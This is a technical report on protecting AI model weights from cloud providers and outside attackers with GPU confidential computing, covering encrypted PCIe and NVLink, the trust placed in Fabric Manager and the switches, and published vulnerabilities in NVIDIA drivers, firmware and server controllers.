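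**Shutdown.** When the guest is finished, the host resets the GPU. The GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before it becomes visible on the bus again. A technician who resets a GPU and assigns it to another machine should find no weights on it.

GPU confidential computing also prevents data from moving directly from GPU memory to the network cards through GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing in its August 2025 release. This removes one way for weights to leave the server, but large models that run across several servers rely on the feature for speed.

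### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

NVIDIA's documents can seem to conflict on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted, but NVIDIA is clear that the H100 does not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA considers it safe from everyday physical attack tools.

Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts traffic to its own memory appears to depend on the product. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell does, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Its memory chips are outside the GPU package, where they are easier to probe. For the B200, which uses HBM, the notes mention only encrypted transfers between the GPU and the confidential VM.

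A developer should assume that weights are unencrypted in the HBM of a B200 or B300. One phrase in the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur suggests otherwise. It refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but doesn't name a product. The paper's detailed description covers data entering and leaving the GPU, with no mention of encrypting HBM.

The firewall blocks host software from the protected region whether or not the memory is encrypted, so encryption matters mainly against physical attacks. A physical attacker would have to open the GPU package and probe the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, so a developer worried about them has to rely on the provider's physical security.

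### What an independent analysis found

Most public knowledge of GPU confidential computing comes from NVIDIA. To check it, Gu and colleagues studied a server with eight H100s and AMD processors. They passed only one GPU through to a confidential VM because their setup did not support more.

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel drivers, which run with high privileges in the guest's operating system, so the researchers added code to record what the drivers did. CUDA, the software that applications use to run programs on NVIDIA GPUs, is closed-source, so they replaced a standard encryption library with a modified version and watched which functions CUDA called. They also examined shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile provider would.

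They identified six paths between the guest and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Read the headers; possibly reorder, repeat or drop calls |
| GSP memory transfers | Small blocks of driver data | Estimate the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory use | See when the GPU records a new fault |
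| Unified memory | Pages moving between main and GPU memory | Read and change queue data used during setup |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed memory | Read the commands and alter the completion signals |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, results and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The calls to the GSP show how these leaks work. The driver encrypts the contents of each call but leaves the headers readable, along with a table of 129 memory addresses that shows where everything is. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can find it in a huge amount of memory by checking whether each page starts with that page's address. The host can then follow the calls as they happen and change the markers that show which one comes next.

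An attacker could use this to learn when the guest is setting up or managing the GPU, and perhaps to disrupt it. Encryption still prevents the attacker from reading the contents of a call or forging one. The setup commands for unified memory are readable but signed, so SEC2 should reject altered ones. The erasure path is more worrying because a false completion signal might lead the driver to treat memory as wiped when it isn't, although the study did not demonstrate such an attack.

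The researchers reported all of this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining metadata. None of their findings exposed weights or prompts, but they could not fully inspect the path that carries the weights. They saw CUDA request keys for the copy engines and call encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's account. They describe the rest of their explanation as "reasoned speculation".

The firmware inside the GPU is closed too, so even basic facts about the design are hard to confirm without NVIDIA's help. According to one NVIDIA talk, the Foundation Security Processor switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does both. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because the customer has to trust both processors anyway.

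The study covers an H100 with two older driver versions, so later releases may have closed some of the leaks, and Blackwell may behave differently. An attacker could also target the confidential VM itself. Breaking into it would give them the weights and control of the GPU without having to defeat the encrypted link. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's version of the confidential VM and four in Intel's.

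### Removing the bounce buffer

Many of the leaks in the study come from the bounce buffer. NVIDIA had to adapt each older data path to shared memory separately, and some still expose their headers or signals. Two PCIe standards offer a simpler arrangement.

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware at each end of the link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential VM accepts a device as trusted. A security manager on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and firmware and passes the evidence to the VM. If the VM accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory directly. A mark on each PCIe packet identifies traffic from a trusted device.

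The driver would no longer have to encrypt each block in software or copy it to shared memory. It could also keep command queues and completion signals in private memory, where the host can't read them. This should prevent much of the metadata leakage, though it might not hide the timing of transfers.

Direct access requires the guest to place more trust in the GPU's firmware. With a bounce buffer, a GPU running malicious firmware can reach only the shared pages of the guest's memory. With TDISP, it could reach private memory as well. That risk is probably worth accepting for a developer whose weights are on the GPU anyway, but the guest's private memory may also hold other secrets, such as decryption keys.

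The processor and the GPU both have to support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Intel's processor support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Nertney and Mandakolathur list TDISP and IDE as an option for Blackwell GPUs with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe inline encryption on the B100 and B200 as a future feature.

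Software support was still incomplete in 2026. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for NVIDIA's driver version 590, which supported only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned for later versions.

Later NVIDIA documents do not show that the change has happened. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, from July 2026, reports tests on an eight-GPU B300 server with Intel TDX, driver version 595 and Linux 6.17 on the host. It still lists encrypted transfers between processor and GPU as a limit on bandwidth. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids as compatible processors, but does not indicate which can use TDISP. A developer renting a B200 or B300 should therefore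 expect a bounce buffer unless the provider can show otherwise.

NVIDIA's newest racks depend less on these standards. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a dedicated link, NVLink-C2C, connects the processors to the GPUs, as in the earlier GB200 racks. NVIDIA describes the Rubin rack as a single security domain that covers its 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. The rack's network cards and drives still need their own protection.

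### Native and attached accelerators

NVIDIA's approach is one way to bring an AI chip inside a protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the options into two groups, depending on whether the chip itself supports confidential computing.

An accelerator with native support isolates its memory, encrypts data on the way in and out, and signs reports about its state. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. The main processor passes along encrypted data that it can't read, so the server needs no confidential VM. In the other version, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator, as NVIDIA's GPUs require. The developer then has to trust two protected environments from two manufacturers.

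An attached accelerator relies on the processor's protected environment. The hardware or the hypervisor may allow only that environment to use the accelerator, or the protected environment may be the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator. In both cases, data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure and also needs memory encryption, isolation within the accelerator and a way to turn off the accelerator's debugging features.

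NVIDIA GPUs can belong to either group. An H100 or B300 has native protection when confidential computing is on. With plain passthrough on a Nitro server, the same chip is an attached accelerator whose security depends on AWS's hypervisor.

AWS's own Trainium chips fit best in the attached group. AWS's promise about operator access covers them as well as GPUs, but it does not include encrypting Trainium's link to the processor or keeping out a hostile hypervisor.

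*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack essay by elsiejang1 that discusses events up to late 2025, states that Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) do not yet support confidential computing. If so, they lack native protection, and a developer would have to rely on Google's isolation of the machine the TPUs are attached to. The essay is weak evidence for the situation in December 2026, since Google may have added support in the meantime.

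The differences matter to developers that use several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. As elsiejang1 argues, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. Encrypting the link between processor and GPU at one provider does little to protect a model's weights if another provider's staff could read them on a different accelerator.

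NVIDIA has also begun to offer protection without a virtual machine. It launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. The product is for frontier developers that run models on someone else's dedicated servers. NVIDIA promises that the developer will operate and verify the environment itself, without having to trust the infrastructure provider. Its product page does not explain what protects the main processor's memory in place of a confidential VM, so a developer cannot tell whether the weights are safe from the provider before they reach the GPU.

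## The boundary between GPUs

GPU confidential computing encrypts data sent between the guest and each GPU, but the GPUs running a large model must also exchange data with one another. On an eight-GPU server, this traffic travels over NVLink and through the NVSwitch chips without reaching the main processors, so neither the confidential VM nor the encrypted PCIe link protects it.

### What crosses NVLink

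Inference software commonly splits a model by dividing each large matrix of weights among the GPUs. Multiplying a vector x by a matrix W then becomes a sum of smaller products:

W x = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₈x₈

Each GPU holds one part of the matrix, such as W₁, and computes one of the products. The GPUs then exchange the products over NVLink and add them up. Engineers call these intermediate values activations.

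Activations are much bulkier than text. Suppose a model represents each token with 16,384 two-byte numbers. The activations for one token at one point in the model then take up about 33 KB, as much as an 8,192-token prompt sent over PCIe. If the model has 100 layers and the GPUs exchange activations twice in each layer, every GPU sends at least 6.5 MB per token.

Someone who recorded this traffic could learn a lot about users' prompts, because the activations are the model's representation of them. Recovering the weights would be harder. An eavesdropper who knew both x₁ and W₁x₁ for enough tokens could solve a set of linear equations for W₁, but a GPU often computes x₁ internally and sends only the product. The recording would probably still help someone train an imitation of the model, since it contains the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

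Sometimes the weights themselves cross NVLink. Some models consist of many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. The software may copy a busy expert to another GPU to share the load. In training, each GPU often stores a slice of the weights and collects the rest from the other GPUs just before it needs them.

Turning NVLink off would avoid the problem, but only for small models. *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes an early version of GPU confidential computing that worked this way. A confidential VM could hold several GPUs, but each ran independently. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that without NVLink, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, NCCL, fell back to an ordinary network connection that carried about 10 MB per second. At that speed, the model in the example would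 spend more than half a second per token just moving activations.

### Hopper's private, unencrypted network

NVIDIA created a mode called Protected PCIe for its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200. It gives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server to one confidential VM. Data still passes between the VM and the GPUs through encrypted bounce buffers, but NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Other customers have no GPUs on the same switches, so their software can't receive that traffic.

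Protected PCIe became generally available with driver version 570, according to NVIDIA's announcement. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, because the switches handle readable activations and are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

NVIDIA supports the mode only on air-cooled servers with exactly this layout of GPUs and switches, according to its August 2025 release notes. In this mode, applications must use NCCL to communicate between GPUs, and developers cannot use NVIDIA's profiling tools.

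NVIDIA's announcement gives performance as the reason for leaving NVLink unencrypted. It lists NVLink encryption as "removed", which suggests that an earlier version of the software had it. *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on the developer forum, has a fuller explanation. A user asked whether a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could but argued that such an attack would be difficult:

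- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to find an analyser that can decode it.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyser.
- The tap might slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer might notice.

The reply calls the design an explicit trade-off between performance and security, made to meet customer demand.

These arguments are reasonable for an intruder who has a few minutes with the server, but weaker for the provider's own staff, who keep the boards for years and replace modules as part of their job. The scarcity of NVLink analysers is also only an assumption in the reply. GPU servers fail so often that a developer could easily mistake a disturbed link for an ordinary fault.

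In stating NVIDIA's security goals, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection from devices inserted on buses "such as PCIe and DDR memory" but don't mention NVLink, and they exclude sophisticated physical attacks. A developer using Protected PCIe therefore depends on the provider's physical security to protect everything the GPUs send each other.

### Blackwell's encrypted links

Blackwell GPUs encrypt data in hardware before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that this places the switches outside the trusted computing base. Someone who tapped the board or took over a switch should see only encrypted data. According to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a third forum thread, the encryption hardware works at close to the full speed of the link.

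This design probably disables NVLink SHARP, which NVSwitches have supported since the H100 and which lets the switch add up the products from several GPUs and return the total. Without the keys, the switch can't read the numbers it would need to add. With encrypted NVLink, a developer should expect the GPUs to do the addition themselves unless NVIDIA documents another method.

Blackwell GPUs were on sale well before customers could use their NVLink encryption. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode that protects up to eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM. But in its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA still limited each VM to one GPU and described the limit as temporary.

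| Driver version | What it made possible |
|---|---|
| 570 | Eight Hopper GPUs in one confidential VM, with unencrypted NVLink |
| 580 (August 2025) | One Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, without NVLink |
| 590 | Eight B200 GPUs in one confidential VM, with encrypted NVLink |
| 595 (in use by mid-2026) | The same protection on B300 servers |

The evidence for version 590 comes from users. In the thread on Blackwell encryption, one person who had been unable to get NVLink working later confirmed that a system with eight B200s ran with "full NVLink encryption". Setup instructions from Targon, a network that rents out computing power, also use version 590 for confidential computing on several Blackwell GPUs. For the B300, NVIDIA states that confidential computing covers up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, and it ran its July 2026 tests on version 595. NVIDIA also packages this protection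 for containers, a common way of distributing server software. The package's *Release Notes* list multi-GPU support for the B200 in version 1.0.0 and for the B300 in version 1.1.0.

NVIDIA has published little about how NVLink encryption works. Outside researchers have studied the H100's PCIe encryption, but comparable public research on Blackwell's NVLink encryption is hard to find. Yin and Wang saw the guest's driver report that NVLink encryption was on, which is useful confirmation but relies on NVIDIA's software.

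### The software that programs the switches

A program called Fabric Manager configures the NVSwitches, setting which GPUs may communicate and which path the data should take. NVIDIA's (2019) guide to the program first covered older servers and now also covers the B200 and B300.

On these newer servers, Fabric Manager shares the work with a second program, the NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its InfiniBand network switches. The Subnet Manager writes the routing tables in the switches. Fabric Manager sets up routing on the GPUs, configures the links and divides the GPUs into partitions. A partition is a group of GPUs that may exchange data over NVLink.

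The B300's switches are not directly visible to the server's operating system. Both programs reach them through a ConnectX-7 bridge, a chip on the GPU board that is physically the same as a network card. The bridge appears to the server as four PCIe devices. Two carry configuration commands and measurements, and the other two let an administrator reset a switch or disable links, so anyone who controls the bridge also controls the network between the GPUs.

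Who that is depends on how the provider rents out the server:

| Arrangement | Who runs Fabric Manager | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | The customer | GPUs and switches |
| Full passthrough | The customer, inside the guest | GPUs and switches |
| Shared NVSwitch | The provider, in a separate service VM | GPUs only |

NVIDIA recommends the shared arrangement because it lets one server hold guests with one, two, four or eight GPUs at full NVLink speed. According to the guide, guests often cannot be trusted, so trusted software has to control the switches. This suits a provider protecting its customers from each other, but in confidential computing the developer trusts its own guest and wants protection from the provider's software.

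Cloud software follows the same pattern. OpenNebula, a platform for running private clouds, puts Fabric Manager in a permanent service VM on each host and hides the switches from guests. Targon's instructions are to install Fabric Manager directly on the host, but they also list a maintenance VM and the guest as options.

The service VM and the guest also communicate while a job runs. On the H100 and later GPUs, a GPU in the guest sends special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager. These packets let the guest obtain its NVLink settings and let Fabric Manager adjust the switches for NVLink SHARP. NVIDIA's software and firmware handle this exchange without any work by the customer. The exchange gives the provider's service VM a direct channel to the guest's GPUs, and a reviewer of the design would need to examine that channel.

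A developer that rents all eight GPUs can avoid depending on the provider's manager if the provider offers full passthrough. This arrangement gives the guest the four bridge devices, so the developer can run both management programs inside its own confidential VM. The provider still has other ways to monitor the switches, including a separate management connection on the board.

### Separate tenants on one B300 server

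Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, tested a setup in which the provider keeps control, using a Supermicro server with eight B300 GPUs and Intel TDX. Fabric Manager ran on the host's side and listed 15 possible partitions: one with eight GPUs, two with four, four with two and eight with one. Activating a partition took 10 to 20 seconds.

Yin and Wang tested the two-GPU partitions most thoroughly. Inside a confidential VM, two GPUs copied data to each other at 510 GB per second. They then ran two such VMs side by side on different partitions. Each VM could see only its own two GPUs, and neither could see the network devices that the host used for management. Yin and Wang describe these as the first public measurements of this mode.

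The results for larger groups are less complete. Two four-GPU VMs started side by side with encrypted NVLink and passed GPU attestation, but software problems kept the researchers from running a workload on them. They could not test a workload on eight GPUs either, because Fabric Manager on the host held outdated information about its partitions. They had to return the server before they could finish. The forum report of eight working B200s fills part of this gap, but it includes no measurements.

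NVIDIA's documentation is also inconsistent about which groups of GPUs a customer can use. Under the Fabric Manager guide, a guest in the shared arrangement can have one, two, four or eight GPUs. The instructions for confidential containers require all the GPUs and switches on a server to go to a single VM. The available group sizes therefore depend on both the provider's software and the hardware.

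Yin and Wang's most important finding for a developer concerns attestation. The tenant can check its confidential VM, the identity and security mode of its GPUs, and the state of NVLink as the guest sees it. It cannot obtain signed evidence of three things that determine where its NVLink traffic goes:

- the Fabric Manager program that the host is running
- the configuration of that program
- the routing tables in the switches

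The tenant can see that its GPUs are connected and working, but it has to trust the host about the path between them. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a service VM that customers can attest, and signing the routing tables. Either change would let a developer detect an altered manager before sending any weights, though signed tables would also require the switches to prove they are using them.

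### A misrouted packet

Suppose a developer stores the two-trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, so it takes up 1 TB and just fits on four B300s. The developer rents GPUs 0 to 3. A dishonest employee of the provider controls a second group, GPUs 4 to 7. The employee also controls Fabric Manager and changes the routing so that packets sent from GPU 0 to GPU 1 go to GPU 5 instead.

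If NVLink were unencrypted, GPU 5 could receive readable activations. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode avoids this attack by never putting two customers on the same switches. On a B300 with encrypted NVLink, GPU 5 receives the packets but has no key to decrypt them, so the employee can't read the activations or any weights in transit.

Encryption can also stop the employee from sending false data to the developer's GPUs if the receiver can detect altered packets. NVIDIA's PCIe encryption does this with an authentication tag and a message counter. Hopper's NVLink is unencrypted, so it cannot have this protection, although Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the same method as covering every path in and out of the GPU. They do not describe Blackwell's NVLink separately, so a developer should ask NVIDIA to confirm that the link's encryption detects altered and repeated packets.

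The attack still makes the model's calculation stall or fail, because GPU 1 never receives the activations it needs. NVIDIA's threat model excludes this kind of denial of service. A mistake can have the same effect. The outdated partition records in Yin and Wang's tests caused errors inside the guest, with no sign that one tenant had received another's data.

The employee can also watch the pattern of traffic without diverting any of it. The switches count the data passing through each port, and monitoring software reads these counters through the bridge. The counts could show when requests arrive, roughly how many tokens the model processes and how the developer has divided the model among the GPUs. In a model with experts, traffic to a GPU rises when tokens need the experts stored there, which might hint at the subject of a conversation. Encrypting the packets does not prevent these leaks,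 though they would reveal much less than the activations.

A more serious attack would happen during setup, before the GPUs agree on their keys. If the employee could add GPU 5 to the developer's group at that point, the other GPUs might share a key with it. Whether this is possible depends on how Blackwell distributes NVLink keys, which NVIDIA's public guides leave largely unexplained. The guest should at least check the signed identity of every GPU in its group and refuse to load weights if one is unfamiliar.

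Yin and Wang tested normal operation and did not try to attack the switches. Their results therefore don't show how well encryption would hold up against a hostile manager, which can only be inferred from NVIDIA's design. Flaws in the firmware of the switches or GPUs could weaken that protection.

### When the switches leave the server

In a 72-GPU rack, the NVSwitches have moved from the GPUs' board to separate switch trays, which are themselves computers. NVIDIA's documentation describes their operating system, NVOS, as based on Linux, with a command line that administrators can log in to. A provider could remove every login from the rack's servers and still have staff logging in to the switches that connect them.

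NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* explains that administrators divide a rack's GPUs into partitions through management software called the NMX Controller or by typing commands on a switch. Until they do, a default partition lets every GPU in the rack communicate with every other. Once they divide the rack, GPUs in different partitions have no path to each other, according to NVIDIA's manual for the switches.

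Because the two-trillion-parameter model spans at least three instances in a GB200 rack, its data must pass through switches that the provider manages, even if nobody can log in to the servers. The provider could also move a GPU to another customer's partition, though by default NVIDIA's driver requires a reset before the GPU can work there. NVIDIA warns that changing partitions disrupts running jobs, so a developer would probably notice a change made during a job but might not notice one made before it started.

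It is doubtful that GB200 racks can offer the same cryptographic protection as a B300 server. NVIDIA's July 2026 description of Blackwell's NVLink encryption names the eight-GPU B200 and B300 systems but no rack. The GB200's Grace processor also has neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV, and Nertney and Mandakolathur require one of them. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, marketing material for the B300 and the later GB300 rack, does advertise support for confidential VMs in a passage that seems to include the rack, but this doesn't establish which links the rack encrypts. A developer should treat protection on a Grace Blackwell rack as the provider's unverified claim about its design until the provider supplies attestation that covers the processors, GPUs and NVLink.

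NVIDIA makes a much stronger claim for the Vera Rubin NVL72, saying that the rack's single security domain protects the GPUs' memory, registers and running programs, and keeps models and prompts isolated even in a shared cloud. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus across its processors, GPUs and NVLink, and is the first to provide confidential computing on this scale. NVLink carries 3.6 TB per second for each GPU, so the encryption has to handle twice as much traffic per GPU as it would in the GB300 rack.

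If the hardware works as described, the provider could route a model's activations through its switches without being able to read them. This would solve the main secrecy problem in the GB200 rack. But neither NVIDIA's product page nor VentureBeat's report explains who controls the switch trays or whether attestation includes their routing tables. Encryption across the rack would protect the data in the misrouting example, but the provider could still interrupt the work or observe its timing.

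### Links between servers

Larger jobs also send data outside the server or rack, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a fast network designed for clusters of computers. This traffic can include activations during inference and weights during training. NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the NVLink domain, so it does not cover these links.

NVIDIA describes several controls for separating customers on InfiniBand. Each customer's partition keys determine which machines may communicate, other keys restrict who can send management commands, and the network checks each device's identity. A partition key is a label attached to a packet and does not encrypt the packet's contents. The provider's network manager assigns these labels, just as Fabric Manager assigns GPUs to partitions, so they protect customers from each other but not from the provider.

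As of August 2025, confidential computing did not support GPUDirect RDMA, so data sent between servers had to take a longer route through the guest. The GPU encrypted the data for the bounce buffer, and the guest decrypted it into private memory, then had to encrypt it again before handing it to the network card. Otherwise, the card and the provider's network would have received readable activations or weights.

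Encryption by the provider's equipment is a weaker substitute. AWS's Nitro Cards, for example, protect traffic against someone tapping a cable, but not against AWS itself. To keep the data secret from the provider as well, the developer's guests need to attest one another, agree on keys and encrypt the traffic themselves.

Yin and Wang did not study links between servers, and NVIDIA's claims about NVLink do not cover them. It is therefore safest to keep a model within one NVLink domain where possible. The two-trillion-parameter model can fit in a single P6-B300 at one byte per parameter, but at two bytes it needs at least two servers, and its activations have to cross the provider's network for every token.

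## Drivers and firmware that must be trusted

Encryption between the guest and the GPUs protects the weights only if the software and firmware at each end work correctly. That code comes from several companies, and the AI developer can update only part of it. A flaw in the rest could give an outsider the access that the provider has taken away from its staff.

### The layers of a GPU server

The table covers the case where a developer rents a virtual machine with all eight GPUs passed through to it. It omits the hypervisor, which the provider usually supplies and updates.

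| Layer | Who writes it | Who updates it | Would a flaw expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference software and GPU libraries | NVIDIA and others | Developer | Yes, because they handle readable weights |
| Container tools | NVIDIA and open-source projects | Developer | Yes, if they run in the same guest |
| GPU kernel driver | NVIDIA | Developer | Yes |
| GPU firmware supplied with the driver | NVIDIA | Developer | Yes |
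| GPU firmware stored on the board | NVIDIA | Provider | Yes |
| NVSwitch firmware | NVIDIA | Provider | On Hopper, any weights that cross NVLink; on Blackwell, mainly traffic patterns |
| Network cards | NVIDIA, or AWS for Nitro Cards | Provider | Only if the guest sends them unencrypted |
| Controller on the GPU board | NVIDIA | Provider | Indirectly, by tampering with the GPUs' firmware or settings |
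| BMC on the main board | Firmware companies and server makers | Provider | Yes on a conventional server; indirectly with confidential computing |
| Main board and processor firmware | Firmware companies, Intel and AMD | Provider | Yes |

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory and devices. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user space. NVIDIA's GPU software includes a kernel driver, which controls the GPU, and user-space libraries such as CUDA and NCCL, which applications call.

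Inference software is the layer most exposed to outsiders because it processes requests from end users. In May 2026, OSG, a research-computing consortium, alerted its members to flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver and in two NVIDIA programs for running models, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM (OSG, 2026). A provider that has locked itself out of the guest can't install fixes for these flaws, so the developer has to.

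The developer and the provider are each responsible for part of the GPU's own firmware. The code for the GPU System Processor comes with the driver, so the developer replaces it when updating the driver. The provider updates the other firmware, which is stored in flash memory on the board and remains there when the power is off. A flaw in either part can be very serious, since the GPU's firmware sets up the firewalls around the weights and handles the encryption keys.

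Even the owner of a server may not know whom to ask for a fix. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company running GPUs in Dell servers asks about a driver flaw. Dell's support staff had told the company to contact NVIDIA, but the company had no NVIDIA support licence. A developer renting servers has to deal with one more company, the cloud provider, and can check the provider's firmware versions itself only where the hardware reports them.

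### Where the driver runs

The kernel driver has complete control over the GPU, so it matters whose operating system it runs in.

| Arrangement | Who runs the driver | What a driver flaw puts at risk | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU passed through to a guest | Developer, in the guest | The developer's own guest | Hypervisor, stored firmware and board controllers |
| Containers on a shared host | Provider, on the host | Every customer on the server | The whole operating system |
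| Bare metal | Developer, on the server | The developer's system, and perhaps stored firmware | Board controllers and firmware updates |

**Passthrough.** To pass a GPU through, the hypervisor assigns it to a guest, sets which memory the GPU may access and resets it afterwards. The hypervisor can do this without understanding the commands that make a GPU run a model, so it doesn't need NVIDIA's driver. The Nitro Hypervisor doesn't support peripheral drivers at all. AWS says that leaving out features such as driver support eliminates whole classes of bugs, including those that let attackers gain privileges through a driver.

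NVIDIA's recent record shows how much trouble this avoids. On 30 September 2026 the company disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU software, 98 of them in the display driver package, which includes the kernel driver. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 63 of the 98 as high severity and 35 as medium. The flaws were in places such as the driver's kernel layer and firmware, and could, among other things, leak data or let attackers run their own code.

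Not all 98 flaws apply to a B300 server, since they cover Windows as well as Linux and some depend on the customer's setup. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), a Hungarian report, presents the release mainly as an update for older cards. With passthrough, a flaw in the kernel driver affects the guest that runs it, but if the provider ran the same driver in its hypervisor, one flaw might expose every guest on the machine.

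A driver flaw from May 2026 is more relevant to the servers discussed here. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes CVE-2026-24187 (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws) as a use-after-free bug in the Linux driver, meaning the driver keeps using memory it has already released. The bug scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker might use it to gain higher privileges and run code. OSG lists driver branch 595 among those affected. NVIDIA used that branch in July for its confidential computing tests on a B300 server, though the tests may have used a corrected release.

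According to the forum thread, CVE-2026-24187 can only be exploited locally, so an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. Provider staff with no login to the guest can't do that, but an attacker who first broke into the developer's inference software could, and might then take over the whole guest, including the model weights.

Even with GPU confidential computing, the guest's driver reads some unprotected signals from memory that the host can change, as Gu and colleagues found on the H100. If the driver mishandled a false value, a hostile host might get into the guest without any login. This attack is unproven, but it gives developers a reason to install driver fixes even when nobody untrusted can log in to the guest.

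With passthrough, the provider still has a lot of code to maintain. The hypervisor has to assign GPUs correctly and recover them after hardware errors. The provider also controls the GPUs' stored firmware and the board controllers, as well as Fabric Manager if the provider runs it.

A provider can also split one GPU among several guests, but this puts NVIDIA software, the Virtual GPU Manager, back on the host. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (May 2026)* (2026) lists the same use-after-free bug in that program, with data disclosure among its possible effects. The September release fixed another 16 flaws in the virtual GPU software. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the worst of them, CVE-2026-47574, was in the Linux manager and scored 9.9. A developer who rents all eight GPUs doesn't need this program and should ask the provider to confirm that its hosts don't run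 it.

A container packages a program with the files it needs but uses the host machine's kernel. Customers whose containers run on the same host also share its GPU driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects each container to that driver by running setup programs on the host with high privileges.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in this setup step that the cloud security company found in 2025. A malicious container could use it to run code as root, the account with full control of the host. An attacker could then steal or change the data and models of every other customer on the machine. The flaw scored 9.0 for severity, and NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also lists data disclosure and tampering as possible results.

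The researchers reported the flaw through a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 was vulnerable. As of 18 July, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, knew of no exploitation, according to the flaw's public record at MITRE (2025). That assessment came only three days after the bulletin, so it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

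Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, a year earlier. It had also used container escapes to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and advises adding at least one that is, such as a virtual machine.

A frontier developer can still use containers inside its own guest. An attacker who escaped from one would get from one of the developer's programs to the rest of the guest, but the hypervisor would still protect other customers and the host. If the weights are in the same guest, they would be exposed, so it is safest for the developer to run only containers it has built itself.

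On bare metal, the developer runs the driver directly on the server and does not have to trust a hypervisor. The developer also gets direct access to hardware that a hypervisor would normally restrict. Without another barrier, anyone who took over the developer's operating system could try to rewrite the firmware of the main board or attached devices.

The provider keeps its access through the BMC and through the systems that prepare machines for each customer. NVIDIA sells software for that preparation, called the Infrastructure Controller, which automates the life cycle of bare metal servers. In September 2026 the company disclosed 14 flaws in it, all fixed in version 2.0. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst, with a score of 9.8, came from login credentials written into the program, and that another came from an important function that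 did not check who was calling it.

A provider could remove every login from its servers and still run such a program on a nearby management network. The flaws would not necessarily let an attacker read GPU memory, but an attacker who controlled how the provider prepares servers would be well placed to tamper with one before a developer rents it.

### Controllers with their own way in

The login on a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) is the clearest example of one outside the operating system. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, technicians who sign in to a BMC can operate the server remotely, update the firmware of the main board and the GPUs, and read performance counters.

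Many server makers build their BMC software on MegaRAC, a product of the American firmware company AMI. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium published CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker on the network get past MegaRAC's login check. It received the maximum severity score of 10. In June 2025 it became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used in practice.

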